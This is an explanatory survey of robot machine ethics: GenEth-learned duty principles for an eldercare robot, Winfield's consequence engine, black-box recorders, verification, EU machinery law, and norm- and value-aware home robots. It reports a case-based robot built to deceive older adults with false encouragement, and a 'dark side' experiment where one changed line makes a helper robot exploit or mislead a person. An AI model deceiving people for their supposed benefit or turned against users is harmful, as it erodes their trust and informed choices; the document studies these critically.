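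In another example, where the battery is low, Liao and colleagues give charging 2 on readiness and reminding −2. If only those scores changed here, the difference would be (2, −4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Clause 8 would no longer match, because it allows a loss of at most three degrees of readiness, and no other clause matches in either direction. The principle would therefore not rank the two actions, and the robot's choice would depend on how the sorting routine handles unranked pairs.

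Clauses can also contradict each other. In the published low-battery example, clause 9 ranks charging above seeking a task, and clause 4 ranks them the other way round. Liao and colleagues say that when this happens there is no ethical justification for choosing either, though they do not mention this instance. The contradiction is harmless there because warning the patient ranks above both. But GenEth guarantees correct verdicts only on the cases it learned from, and both gaps concern the everyday question of when to recharge. An ethicist could add a case for each gap and run the program again.

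### The clause and its cases as a justification

Liao and colleagues also work through the case of a patient who has refused the medicine after a reminder. The robot warns the patient that it will notify the overseer. Warning prevents as much harm as notifying, but it violates the patient's autonomy by one degree rather than two.

If someone asks why the robot did not charge its battery instead, clause 7 and the two actions' scores give the answer. Warning scores better on preventing harm, which outweighs the patient's autonomy and the robot's readiness. The two actions score equally badly on good to the patient, so the explanation omits that duty. The explanation is contrastive, and it is faithful because the clause it cites actually ranks warning above charging. It is also a justification because it names the duties the action upheld.

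Liao and colleagues get these answers by treating the choice as a debate. Each action's scores are an argument for doing it, and a clause that ranks another action higher attacks that argument. The action whose argument survives is the justified one. They developed this method because the existing robot could not explain its actions, but the method's output is a set of formulas that someone would still have to turn into sentences for a patient.

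The Andersons want the robot to cite its cases as well. GenEth links each case to the clause it satisfies. If a driver asked why the car took control, the car could answer that staying in lane mattered more than the driver's autonomy, and that ethicists had reached the same verdict about a driver weaving on an empty road. A listener can dispute such an answer by pointing out how the present situation differs from the cited case.

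But a clause comes only partly from the cases that satisfy it. In the driving example, the case of the weaving driver also raised a bound in the other clause, even though the case does not satisfy that clause. A full account of a clause's origin would have to include the cases that limited it. For the eldercare robot, Liao and colleagues left formalising the connection between the principle and its cases to future work.

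### A Turing test for ethics

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth's principles by giving five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions and comparing their answers with the program's. They call this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by comparing its answers with a person's. The questions covered medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving.

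The five ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers (88%), and no majority opposed it on any question. But one of them was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers (about 85%).

About 60% of the questions came from the cases on which GenEth had trained, and its principles always reproduce the verdicts on those cases. The answers to these questions show whether other ethicists accept the project's verdicts, but not how well the principles generalise. The overall figure does not separate these questions from the rest. The Andersons expect to improve the figure by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That might work, but it would also weaken the test, because the ethicists would be judging the program's description of a situation and might not notice what it had left out.

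The test did not cover the seven-duty principle that the eldercare robot uses. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports that the team evaluated the seven-duty version in scenarios on a Nao simulator. Neither evaluation shows whether patients would accept the robot's decisions or understand its reasons.

### Whose verdicts count

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to relying on ethicists' intuitions at all. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details changed people's intuitions, and claim that ethicists do no better than anyone else. Their evidence for the second claim is indirect because, as they admit in a footnote, the review they cite is about whether ethicists follow their own moral advice.

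The Andersons reply that ethicists agree about many particular cases, and that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how people should treat each other. They say machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may have no way to avoid deciding, because not choosing is also a choice. That is certainly true of a robot whose patient has just refused a medicine, because if the robot does nothing, the patient misses a dose and nobody else knows.

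Even if the ethicists all agree, the patient might disagree with them. Suppose a woman refuses a painkiller because it makes her too dizzy to walk to the garden, and she would rather be in pain than stay indoors. The robot's ten perceptions don't include her reason. Respecting her autonomy is one of the robot's duties, but the ethicists have decided how much weight that duty gets.

Dennis and Fisher think a robot may have to find out what a person wants, and how strongly, before it intervenes. Their example is a home robot that checks whether a smoker knows the risks and, if so, doesn't interfere. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) instead proposes assistants whose ethical character can be adjusted to local requirements, though someone still has to choose the setting.

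### Who sets the duties and scales

GenEth prompts for a new duty only when a feature of a case or a contradiction requires one, so the designers did not simply invent the duties. Liao and colleagues contrast this with systems whose designers assign weights arbitrarily. But the same project ethicist developed the seven duties and supplied the examples for the decision tree, so the robot reflects a narrower consensus than the term usually implies. The duties are also an odd mixture. Dennis and Fisher note that they include both "readiness", which is mostly about battery charge, and something as abstract as "good".

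Hooker and Kim argue that no score for autonomy can protect people properly. They imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison to raise its share price. If ten thousand shareholders each gain one point, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to prevent this, but with only one shareholder, −2 would be enough.

This would be a serious problem if the eldercare robot added up its scores, but it does not. If a clause requires that autonomy be no worse, no amount of benefit can offset a loss of autonomy under that clause. However, four of the ten published clauses set no limit on the loss of autonomy. Under clause 7, one degree less harm can justify any violation of autonomy, and under clause 8 a slightly better-kept commitment can do the same. GenEth starts with the lowest bounds and raises them only when a case requires it, so it will not set a limit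 unless an ethicist's case called for one.

Hooker and Kim would derive the rules from logic. On their account, an agent may act only if it can rationally believe that it could still act for the same reasons if everyone with those reasons did the same. Stealing a watch because it is easy fails this test, since shops would lock up their watches if everyone did it. They define a violation of autonomy as interference with another person's plans without that person's informed consent. A patient could therefore consent in advance to the robot calling a nurse.

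### What the robot can perceive

All of this depends on the ten perceptions being correct. Dennis and Fisher found that demonstrations of ethical robots generally either kept perception very simple or gave the robot the facts directly. If the robot mistakes "in a minute" for a refusal, it will threaten to notify the overseer, and its explanation will be faithful but based on a false belief.

Liao and colleagues address errors that make a robot's perceptions contradict each other. Suppose the sensors report that the battery is both low and fully charged. The robot has a rule that a low battery is not fully charged. It has another that a fully charged battery is not low, but this applies only if the battery is working normally. If the robot also perceives that the battery is abnormal, the second rule doesn't apply, so the robot rejects "fully charged" and keeps "low battery". The method cannot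 detect a mistaken perception that doesn't contradict anything else.

Language models could help the robot interpret what patients say. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger, 2026) describes ElliQ, a companion robot for isolated older people that already uses language models to talk with its users. Such a model might distinguish a firm refusal from a postponement, though it would also make mistakes.

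### Cases from several ethical theories

The eldercare robot has one principle, built from cases on which ethicists agree. Because people disagree about ethics, Chen, Arkin and colleagues, in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, keep separate sets of cases for utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care, virtue ethics and "folk morality", meaning the opinions of ordinary people.

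In the example, a Nao robot watches an older adult practise sorting pills and gives feedback. It has to choose between an accurate assessment and false encouragement, which might keep a frustrated person from giving up. The cases come from two surveys in early 2020. One collected 100 responses on Mechanical Turk for folk morality, and the other collected 22 valid responses from ethics experts for the five theories.

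Each case records whether the person's performance is acceptable or poor, whether they are calm or frustrated, and a probability for each action, taken from the survey answers. Somebody selects a theory in advance, and the robot finds the case under that theory that best matches the current situation. It picks an action at random according to the case's probabilities, then picks a gesture, such as a happy movement. If a case gave deception a probability of 0.6, the robot would deceive people in that situation about six times out of ten.

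This takes disagreement into account, whereas GenEth learns only from settled cases. It also makes the robot's choices harder to justify. The 60% chance of deception comes from the survey, but nothing in the program explains why the robot deceived one person and told another the truth. The architecture also does not determine which theory to use.

Chen and colleagues built the cases from the surveys, so the surveys are not evidence that the robot behaves well. The researchers were still implementing the system and planned to study how people respond to it. They cite an earlier survey in which most participants accepted deception that benefited them, even though it reduced their trust in robots. However, those participants were not a vulnerable group.

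False encouragement is also a problem for a robot that is supposed to explain itself. If the person asks, "Why did you look so pleased?", a faithful answer would be that the robot did it to encourage them to continue, even though they had sorted the pills badly. That answer would end the deception, and probably the encouragement too. To maintain the deception, the robot would have to give a false reason, and the person might go home believing that they can sort their own medicine.

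## A robot that simulates consequences and records its decisions

The eldercare robot scores its actions by running its current perceptions through a decision tree, without predicting what each action would cause. A group led by Alan Winfield at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a robot that predicts the consequences of its actions. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes its "consequence engine", a simulator that models the robot, the people near it and their surroundings. Twice a second, the simulator tests the robot's next possible actions and rules out those with bad consequences.

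### The loop

The engine works as follows:

1. A tracking system supplies the positions and headings of the robot and of anyone nearby.
2. For each possible action, the engine simulates the next ten seconds, including how the other people are likely to move.
3. An evaluator scores each outcome for the robot and for the person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. A "safety/ethical logic" compares the scores of all the actions and passes on the acceptable ones.
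5. The robot's ordinary controller picks one of these and carries it out, and the loop starts again.

In the researchers' example, a person is walking towards a hole, and a robot nearby has four possible actions.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
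| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls into the hole |

If every action leaves the person equally safe, the logic passes the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it passes whichever actions are least dangerous to the person. Here the least dangerous action is "ahead right", so the robot drives into her path, although two other actions would have kept the robot safe.

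As printed, the rule has a gap. Suppose the person has stopped short of the hole, and the only risk to her is that the robot might bump into her on the right. The robot's four actions then score 0, 0, 4 and 0 for her. The rule allows all three actions that score 0, including one that takes the robot into the hole. A second comparison, using the robot's own scores, would fix this.

In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield gives a practical reason for judging actions by their results. A simulator can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues. The eldercare robot is a partial counterexample because its designers started from a list of duties, though several of those duties concern outcomes.

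### Keeping another robot out of a hole

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. Robot A had the engine. Robot H stood in for a person, and could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole, a virtual 60 cm square in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. Cameras tracked the robots, and the simulator ran on a laptop because the e-puck's own computer was too weak. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, or 30 actions of ten seconds each.

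Most of A's possible actions were to drive to a point on a grid. A formula favoured points near A's goal, but if the simulation showed another robot in danger, it favoured points near that robot more strongly. In these experiments, the engine drew A towards the robot it was meant to rescue, although Winfield describes it in an article on Robohub as a governor that only inhibits bad actions.

On its own, A avoided the hole every time. When H headed for the hole, A left its route, intercepted H and then continued to its goal. This worked in every run because H automatically turns away from obstacles. A person in a hurry might step round a small robot and fall in anyway.

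In the third trial, two H-robots started at equal distances from the hole, both pointing towards it. Over 33 runs, A rescued at least one of them in about 58%, both in 9%, and neither in about 14 runs. In one of these 14, A detected that both were in danger, tried to reach both, and turned back towards its goal once it was too late. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, calls this dithering.

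Even the successes were partly due to luck. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one H-robot first, and A went to that one. A's controller kept no record of its previous choices, which was probably part of the problem. A BDI agent would have adopted one rescue as its intention and kept to it until it succeeded or became impossible. Choosing an H-robot at random and sticking with it would probably have saved more of them.

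The team did not claim that an ethicist would accept A as ethical in any formal sense. They called it "minimally ethical".

### A humanoid that puts safety before orders

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the idea to two Nao robots, one of which again played the human. They used Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics only to demonstrate the method. Under these laws, a robot must not injure a human or allow one to come to harm through inaction. It must obey humans unless this conflicts with the first law, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two.

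The arena had two tables, and the researchers designated one of them as dangerous. About once a second, the robot works out from the human's gaze which table they are heading for. It then considers at most five destinations: the two tables and three points on the human's predicted path. It discards any point it could not reach before the human, and simulates the rest. It calculates the human's safety for each destination as

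1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the distance in metres between the human's final position and the dangerous table. This gives about 0.08 at the table itself, 0.5 at 25 cm and almost 1 at a metre. If the human's safety is above 0.75, which means they stop more than about 36 cm away, the robot scores the destination by its own safety and by whether going there obeys any order. If the human's safety is 0.75 or lower, nothing else counts.

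| Situation | What the robot did | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is set to go to the dangerous table, and the human stands still and gives no order | Went to the safe table | It protects itself |
| The human orders it to the dangerous table | Went to the dangerous table | Obedience comes before its own safety |
| The human walks towards the dangerous table | Stepped in the way, nearer to the danger than the human | Human safety comes before its own safety |
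| The same, but the human has ordered it to the other table | Stopped the human, then obeyed | Human safety comes before obedience |

The robot had two advantages in the last two experiments. It could walk more than twice as fast as the human's stand-in, and the stand-in always stopped when the robots came within half a metre of each other.

The new version also changes course only if the best destination scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best, which prevents small measurement errors from making it switch. This might reduce dithering, but the experiments never put two people in danger at once. If two rescues scored the same, the robot would still need another way to choose between them.

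### Rules that a program can check

Both robots used a formula to make the ethical choice, which can make the reasons for that choice hard to extract. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, kept the simulator but replaced the formula with explicit BDI rules. The simulator supplies beliefs about what each plan would lead to, and the rules select a plan. The researchers again used Asimov's laws as an example, and tested the system on Nao robots.

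They also added a planner that generates its own options when needed. A layer that can only veto proposals from the robot's ordinary controller cannot rescue anyone if the controller never proposes a rescue. It could follow Asimov's rule against injuring people, but not his rule against allowing harm through inaction.

Writing the choice as rules makes formal verification possible, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. Bremner's team used model checking. The checker takes a model M of the program, covering every way it could run, and tests whether a property φ holds in all of them, written M ⊨ φ. In the notation of the ShopWorld rules, a suitable property might be

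G (safePlanExists → ¬choosesHarmfulPlan)

If the robot believes that some plan would keep the human safe, it never chooses one that it believes would harm them. Suppose the robot has five plans and makes three yes-or-no predictions about each: whether the human comes to harm, whether the robot obeys its orders and whether the robot itself comes to harm. This gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations, which is too many to test with real robots, but a computer can check them all.

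Dennis, Fisher and Winfield had taken a first step in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). According to Dennis and Fisher, they converted the e-puck's numerical scores into logical comparisons of how severe an outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it. In the 2019 system, the checker builds its model directly from the code of the decision rules, so the program the researchers verified is less likely to differ from the one the robot runs.

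The proof covers only the robot's reasoning. Bremner and colleagues accept that they cannot show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, only that it acts "for the right reasons". If the robot's estimate of the hole's position were off by a metre, it could steer somebody into the hole without breaking the rule. The proof is also limited by the specification. Asimov's laws do not determine whom to save when two people are in danger and the robot can reach only one, so a robot that provably obeyed them could still hesitate.

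### Answering "why did you?" and "what would you do if?"

The engine simulates the alternatives before the robot acts, so the robot can store the results and use them to answer contrastive questions. If the person by the hole asks why the robot drove into her, it can reply that she would have fallen in if it had taken any of the other three actions. If she asks why it did not stand still, it can answer from the last row of the table alone. The ShopWorld robot had to plan again to find its counterfactual, but this robot can report the comparison that decided its action, so its answer is faithful.

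The Nao may still be wrong about what would have happened, because it assumes that people walk in a straight line to their goal. If the person had seen the hole and was about to turn, the robot would truthfully report its prediction even though she was in no danger. She could correct the assumption if the robot mentioned it.

The stored results also cover only the actions that the robot simulated. Both robots simulated only moves to different places, so neither could explain why it did not shout a warning. After the trial with two H-robots, a faithful answer to "Why did you save that one?" would sometimes have been that the engine happened to detect danger to that H-robot first, but this would not justify the choice.

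The robot would need to run a new simulation to answer "What would you do if I stopped here?" It could set the person's speed to zero, run the loop from there and report the action it would choose without carrying it out. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) describes something similar for robots that tell each other stories. One robot simulates an action without performing it and describes it aloud. A second robot with the same kind of engine then runs what it heard in its own simulator. The what-if answer is faithful if the robot uses the same model and rules as it would in reality. An owner could use such answers to discover bad behaviour before it happens.

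The hole and table experiments used robots in place of people throughout, so the results do not show whether people would understand such answers or find them useful.

### The ethical black box

Stored simulations are also useful after an accident. Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, to record what the robot's sensors detected and how its control system responded. Bremner's team built a version that logs the operation of the robot's ethical layer. They argue that people need to be able to follow how the robot got from its sensor data to its decision, so the data alone are not enough.

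A bystander and an accident investigator would need different things from such a record. The woman by the hole wants one reason, given immediately and in plain words. The e-puck's engine runs 30 simulations every half second, or 216,000 an hour, and she needs perhaps one or two of them. An investigator, with weeks to work, may need all of them, along with the raw sensor data and the software version. If the robot had let her fall, the investigator would want to know whether the tracking system had put the hole in the wrong place, the simulator had mispredicted her path, or the rules had led to a bad choice. The robot's own explanation would be of limited use because it would be based on the assumption that the sensor readings and the simulation were correct.

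Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion piece from August 2026, describes a hypothetical accident of this kind without a recorder. A forklift's automatic brake fails to detect a colleague who steps out from behind boxes, and the driver only just stops in time. Nobody can establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

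Investigators also need access to the record. Bremner and colleagues note that some partly autonomous cars already have recorders, but the manufacturers have let only their own experts see the data. Bremner and colleagues think the value of outside scrutiny outweighs companies' fears about liability. A recorder could also store what the robot told people, so that an investigator could check whether the robot's explanations matched its decisions. But the recorder would also capture the movements of everyone nearby, which would be a serious intrusion in a home or hospital.

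### One changed line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield also raised an objection to their own work in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016). Their robot, Walter, helps a person playing a guessing game for a reward. It predicts the results of her choices and steps in if she is about to make the wrong one. The researchers then changed the single line of code that evaluates how desirable an action is. Walter became competitive and used the same knowledge of the game to take the winnings for itself before she could choose.

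A designer could just as easily make such a robot aggressive by having it favour actions that make the player lose. Walter could then point her towards the wrong choice. If the designer of the hole robot reversed the comparison of the person's scores, the robot would stand aside and let her fall. To protect people, a robot must be able to predict what will harm them, and somebody else can use that ability to harm them. The researchers worry about robots that compete with people for the benefit of whoever programmed them.

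One reply is that leaving out the ethics would not remove the danger, because a delivery robot or an autonomous car has to predict people's movements anyway to avoid hitting them. Another is that the later robots keep the ethical layer separate from the rest of the controller, so an inspector can check it independently. A model checker would find that the altered rules no longer met the specification.

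This second reply works against mistakes and tampering if somebody repeats the check on the software the robot is actually running. A manufacturer that wants a competitive robot could still write a different specification or skip the check. A black box might reveal what had happened, but only after the harm and only if outsiders could read it. Preventing deliberate misuse therefore depends on standards and laws.

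### What standards and EU law require

The main technical standard is IEEE 7001-2021, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It grades the transparency of autonomous systems from level 0 (none) to level 5, separately for groups including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, level 3 requires a robot to briefly explain what it has just done when asked, and level 4 also requires it to answer what it would do in a given situation. A robot with an excellent recorder but no speech could therefore score well for investigators and badly for users. The standard is voluntary, and whoever applies it chooses the level.

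The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, goes further in one respect by requiring certain machines to be adapted, where relevant, to communicate their planned actions in a way operators can understand, including "what it is going to do and why". They must also respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures or facial expressions.

The duty is narrower than it sounds:

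- It covers only machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. A robot with fixed, handwritten rules might fall outside it.
- It is one of several ergonomic principles for reducing the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress. An operator is somebody who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine.
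- It concerns planned actions, so it does not expressly require an answer to "why did you?" afterwards.
- The regulation excludes machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. It also excludes many household appliances that other EU rules on electrical and radio equipment already cover, so some home robots may be exempt.

The regulation's safety requirements are mandatory, but if the state of the art makes one impossible to meet, the manufacturer only has to come as close as it can. The provision also does not explicitly require the reason given to be faithful, so it is unclear whether a rationalisation would satisfy it.

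The duty does not yet apply as of October 2026, because the machinery regulation applies only from 20 January 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended that regulation in July 2026 but did not change this date or the wording on planned actions. It moved machinery out of the part of the EU's AI Act whose rules for high-risk systems apply directly. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect several parts of the AI Act, including its rules on automatic logging, which could bring some robots closer to having a black box.

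Social Europe objects that this leaves machinery without equivalent AI-specific rules for about two years. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the general health and safety requirements still apply in the meantime, and that how well the new arrangement works will depend on what the Commission writes. Neither change would do much for a passer-by. A nurse using a care robot would be an operator, but a wheelchair user who found a delivery robot blocking the kerb ramp would not, so the provision would give her no right to be told what the robot was about to do.

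## Home robots that work out which norms and values apply

Suppose a home robot reads the post aloud to its owner at breakfast. The family may find this helpful, but it is rude if guests are present and the letter is from a hospital. The ShopWorld robot got such facts from its simulator, but a home robot has to work out from its cameras and microphones what kind of occasion it is in, and then which norms or values apply. SONAR, an architecture from the Netherlands, does this mostly with handwritten rules. The European VALAWAI project plans to rely more on language models.

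### How SONAR interprets a situation

*SONAR* (Dell’Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) describes a set of programs that run side by side and send each other messages. Each "worker" program has one job, such as vision, speech or posture. A "manager" program collects their data every 0.2 seconds and turns it into beliefs. For example, to form the belief that Davide said hello, the manager needs the camera to recognise Davide and the microphone to pick up the word. A BDI program then decides what to do. The messages use a standard protocol, so designers can attach a different robot without rewriting the rest.

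SONAR uses three kinds of rules:

| Kind of rule | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social interpretation | Gives a measurement a social meaning | If the distance is low, the situation is very likely personal |
| Obligation or prohibition | Requires or forbids a goal or action | Greet a person at a social distance if you have not greeted them yet |
| Behaviour qualification | Sets the manner of an action | If the situation is personal, speak quietly |

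The robot repeats the following cycle:

1. The BDI program asks the manager for new beliefs.
2. It infers further beliefs from them, for example that the person it can see is the one to talk to.
3. It works out which norms apply and what its own social role is.
4. It adopts goals and chooses plans that fit those norms.
5. It sends the actions to the workers, which use the qualification rules to set details such as volume and speed.

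Each obligation or prohibition is a triple ⟨s, z, t⟩, where s is the condition, z says whether the norm obliges or prohibits, and t is the goal or action concerned. The greeting norm is

⟨social_distance ∧ socially_related_situation ∧ not_greeted(person), oblig, greet(person)⟩

A designer could write a norm about the post in the same form, as ⟨guest_present ∧ private(letter), prohib, read_aloud(letter)⟩. The robot could then cite this norm if its owner asked why it had stopped reading. It would need a longer record to answer the same question in the evening, because SONAR's short-term memory keeps beliefs for only a minute.

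Many of the rules contain vague words such as "low" and "medium". SONAR interprets these using fuzzy logic, which lets a measurement belong to several categories at once, each to a degree between 0 and 1. Two metres might be a "low" distance to degree 0.8 and a "medium" distance to degree 0.2. If the rule for low distances specifies a quiet voice and the rule for medium distances a medium one, the program combines them according to these degrees to set a single volume. With a fixed boundary between the categories, a small change in distance could make the robot jump from a quiet voice to a medium one.

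### Twenty-five conversations with a Nao

In December 2022, 25 adults at Delft University of Technology each had two conversations with a Nao robot, in random order. In one, the robot used SONAR's norms and rules, and in the other it only replied to what people said. DialoGPT, a language model trained on Reddit discussions, generated the robot's replies in both.

Participants had five tasks: greet the robot, put on a captain's hat and play the captain, tell it a secret (invented if they liked), show interest in an object on the table, and say goodbye. The SONAR robot was supposed to recognise each task and adapt, for example by saluting a captain and calling them "Sir".

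| Task | Responded correctly when it should | Responded at the wrong time | Failed to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| Captain's hat | 25 | 11 | 0 |
| Secret | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| Interest in an object | 13 | 26 | 16 |
| Goodbye | 16 | 3 | 9 |

(The rows need not add up to 25, because some participants skipped a task and the robot could respond more than once.)

On average, the robot responded correctly in 77% of conversations. Many of its mistakes came from weak perception or crude rules. It acted as a subordinate whenever it saw the hat, even if the hat was still on the table. If asked why it was saluting, it could have faithfully explained that it believed it was talking to a captain, but that belief would have been false. A home robot that recognised guests by an unfamiliar coat in the hall would make the same kind of mistake.

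Participants rated the SONAR robot significantly higher on 21 of 65 questions. The largest difference was in how appropriate they found its behaviour. Dell’Anna and Jamshidnejad report no correction for testing so many questions, but chance alone would have produced only about three such results. They claim in their abstract that people trusted the SONAR robot more, but report no significant difference in trust in their results section. Still, participants were more willing to say they would follow its advice.

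It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the norms, because the SONAR robot also asked questions, started new topics and moved more expressively. Of the 23 people who noticed a difference, eight described the other robot as more passive. A fairer comparison would have used an equally lively robot that ignored the situation. The study also didn't test whether people understood the robot's reasons, and Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad leave norm-based explanations to future work.

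### Learning what "close" means

SONAR can adapt the meanings of the vague words in its rules. Suppose a rule is to keep a medium distance in sociable situations. The robot watches how far apart people stand then, until it has enough observations. It stretches its scale to cover the distances it has seen, moves the range that counts fully as "medium" towards their average, and adjusts the width of that range to match their standard deviation (a measure of spread). If people stand 1 metre apart on average with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the range should end up running from about 0.85 to 1.15 metres. Distances outside it count as medium to a smaller degree.

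The researchers tested this only in simulation, because a single session with each participant would have given the Nao too little data. They invented two societies and generated 1,000 observations for each run, spread equally over eight types of situation. The robot updated its categories for a type of situation after either 10 or 40 observations of it. When it had perfect information, the first update came at the 73rd observation overall with the lower threshold and at the 313th with the higher one. The error in the category centres averaged between 6 and 15 over a whole run, but only 0.30 to 0.36 over the last 200 observations (zero would be a perfect match). It fell almost as far when the robot misjudged the situation 20% of the time.

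The two societies were very similar, though. A medium distance averaged 0.92 metres in one and 1 metre in the other, and the volumes were identical. The robot started with a generic scale from 0 to 1, so much of its learning was finding the right scale for metres and decibels. The results are weak evidence of whether it could move between cultures that differ substantially.

Adaptation also leaves the rules unchanged, so a robot could learn how loudly a family talks but not that the family keeps its medical letters private. Somebody would have to write that norm by hand, and Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad accept that nobody can do this for every situation.

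### One norm in many places

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, try to make each written norm go further by separating it from any particular place. They define an institution as

I = ⟨Arts, Roles, Acts, Norms⟩

where Arts is a set of artefacts, meaning the objects the institution uses. Their example is football, which has a ball and goals, roles such as goalkeeper and referee, acts such as attacking, and norms such as "a goalkeeper must defend their own goal". They write this norm as must((goalkeeper, defend, ownGoal)). It doesn't mention any actual person or object.

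A separate description, the domain, lists the people and robots present, the objects around them, and what each can do. A "grounding" connects the institution to the domain. When children play football in a meadow, for example, the grounding makes two trees the goal, the meadow the pitch and a boy called Tom the goalkeeper. Robots at a football tournament can use the same institution with a different grounding.

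The same approach would suit the hospital letter. A designer could define an institution for visits, with the roles of host, guest and helper, and the norm mustNot((helper, disclose, hostSecret)). The grounding would map the robot to helper, the owner's aunt to guest, the letter to hostSecret, and reading it aloud to disclose. If the aunt later moved in, the designer would only have to change her role. The robot could also explain the general norm separately from the facts that made it apply. An owner could then agree that helpers should keep secrets from guests but object that the aunt is family.

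The formalism makes that reply awkward, because each person can have only one role in an institution, so the aunt cannot be both a guest and a family member. The robot also needs a way to recognise that a visit has begun. SONAR's interpretation rules handle this kind of recognition, so the two approaches could complement each other.

### VALAWAI's plan for a value-aware robot

Norms will not cover every situation, so a robot may have to fall back on what people consider important. *Values in Social Robots*, by Abbo and Belpaeme, describes the plan for social robots in VALAWAI ("value-aware artificial intelligence"), an EU-funded research project. The paper starts with the example of a host who tells visitors, "You can remove your shoes if you want." Some guests are glad to, while others feel uncomfortable and must decide whether to comply.

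The VALAWAI project defines a value as a preference over states of the world, whereas the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as deeply held beliefs that guide people across many situations. VALAWAI's definition handles context easily because the state includes any guests. An owner can prefer to have the letter read aloud when only the family is present, and prefer not to when guests are there. But a home can be in too many states for anybody to rank them all, so the robot has to generalise from a few known preferences.

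Abbo and Belpaeme therefore want language models to interpret the situation and reason about the values involved. Their architecture has three levels:

| Level | Its job | What it might do with the letter |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Operates sensors and actuators | Supplies camera images and speaks |
| C1 | Integrates information and controls execution | Detects an unfamiliar face and runs the reading routine |
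| C2 | Supervises and adjusts behaviour | Judges that the letter is private and stops the reading |

The design is inspired by global neuronal workspace theory, which explains consciousness through the interaction of different parts of the brain. The robot would not need to be conscious for the architecture to work.

All of this was still a plan in 2025, whereas SONAR was already running on a robot. The researchers had finished focus groups, a literature review and tests of existing AI models. They intended to build the architecture on the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework for robot software, and then test it with users from varied backgrounds. In an experiment later that year, two robots took part in a task about values, but they followed a script, so the experiment did not test the architecture.

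The project also aims to build robots that can explain why they do something or refuse to do it. Abbo and Belpaeme point out that language models do not reason in a transparent or verifiable way, and are considering a formal model of values as an alternative. If a language model stops the reading and then writes a sentence about privacy, there is no guarantee that privacy was the reason. A robot could instead use the language model only to describe the scene, and have a separate program choose the action from recorded preferences. It could then at least cite the preference that determined its action.

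### What people want from such a robot

*Users' Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2023) reports on focus groups in which 17 volunteers from northern Italy, aged 15 to 29, designed 12 home robots. Nine designs gave an owner or administrator the final say when people gave conflicting orders. Two groups suggested that the robot should freeze. One participant proposed that it ask for reasons before deciding. For example, if one person told it to clear the table and another told it not to, it could learn that the second person wanted another glass of water.

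The participants worried most about physical harm, then about privacy. But the facilitator had already asked them to think about both, so it is unclear whether they would have raised either unprompted. Abbo and Belpaeme conclude that people are largely unaware that a robot's behaviour might conflict with their values. That is plausible, but a small group of young Italians is too little evidence for a conclusion about people in general.

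Their plan also cites a literature review, *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, as finding 26 "concerns" under eight values. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), who wrote the review, call these topics, because some are benefits, such as companionship for lonely people. They first drew 24 topics under nine values from 43 papers on robots in healthcare, education and homes. After discussions with six experts on ethics and technology, they settled on 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare.

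The list is useful for a home with visitors because one of its topics is consent, which covers the risk that a robot invades bystanders' privacy. A guest whom the robot films at dinner, for example, has probably never agreed to it. But the review offers little evidence about homes, since 24 of its 43 papers were mainly about healthcare and only one was classed as being about the home.

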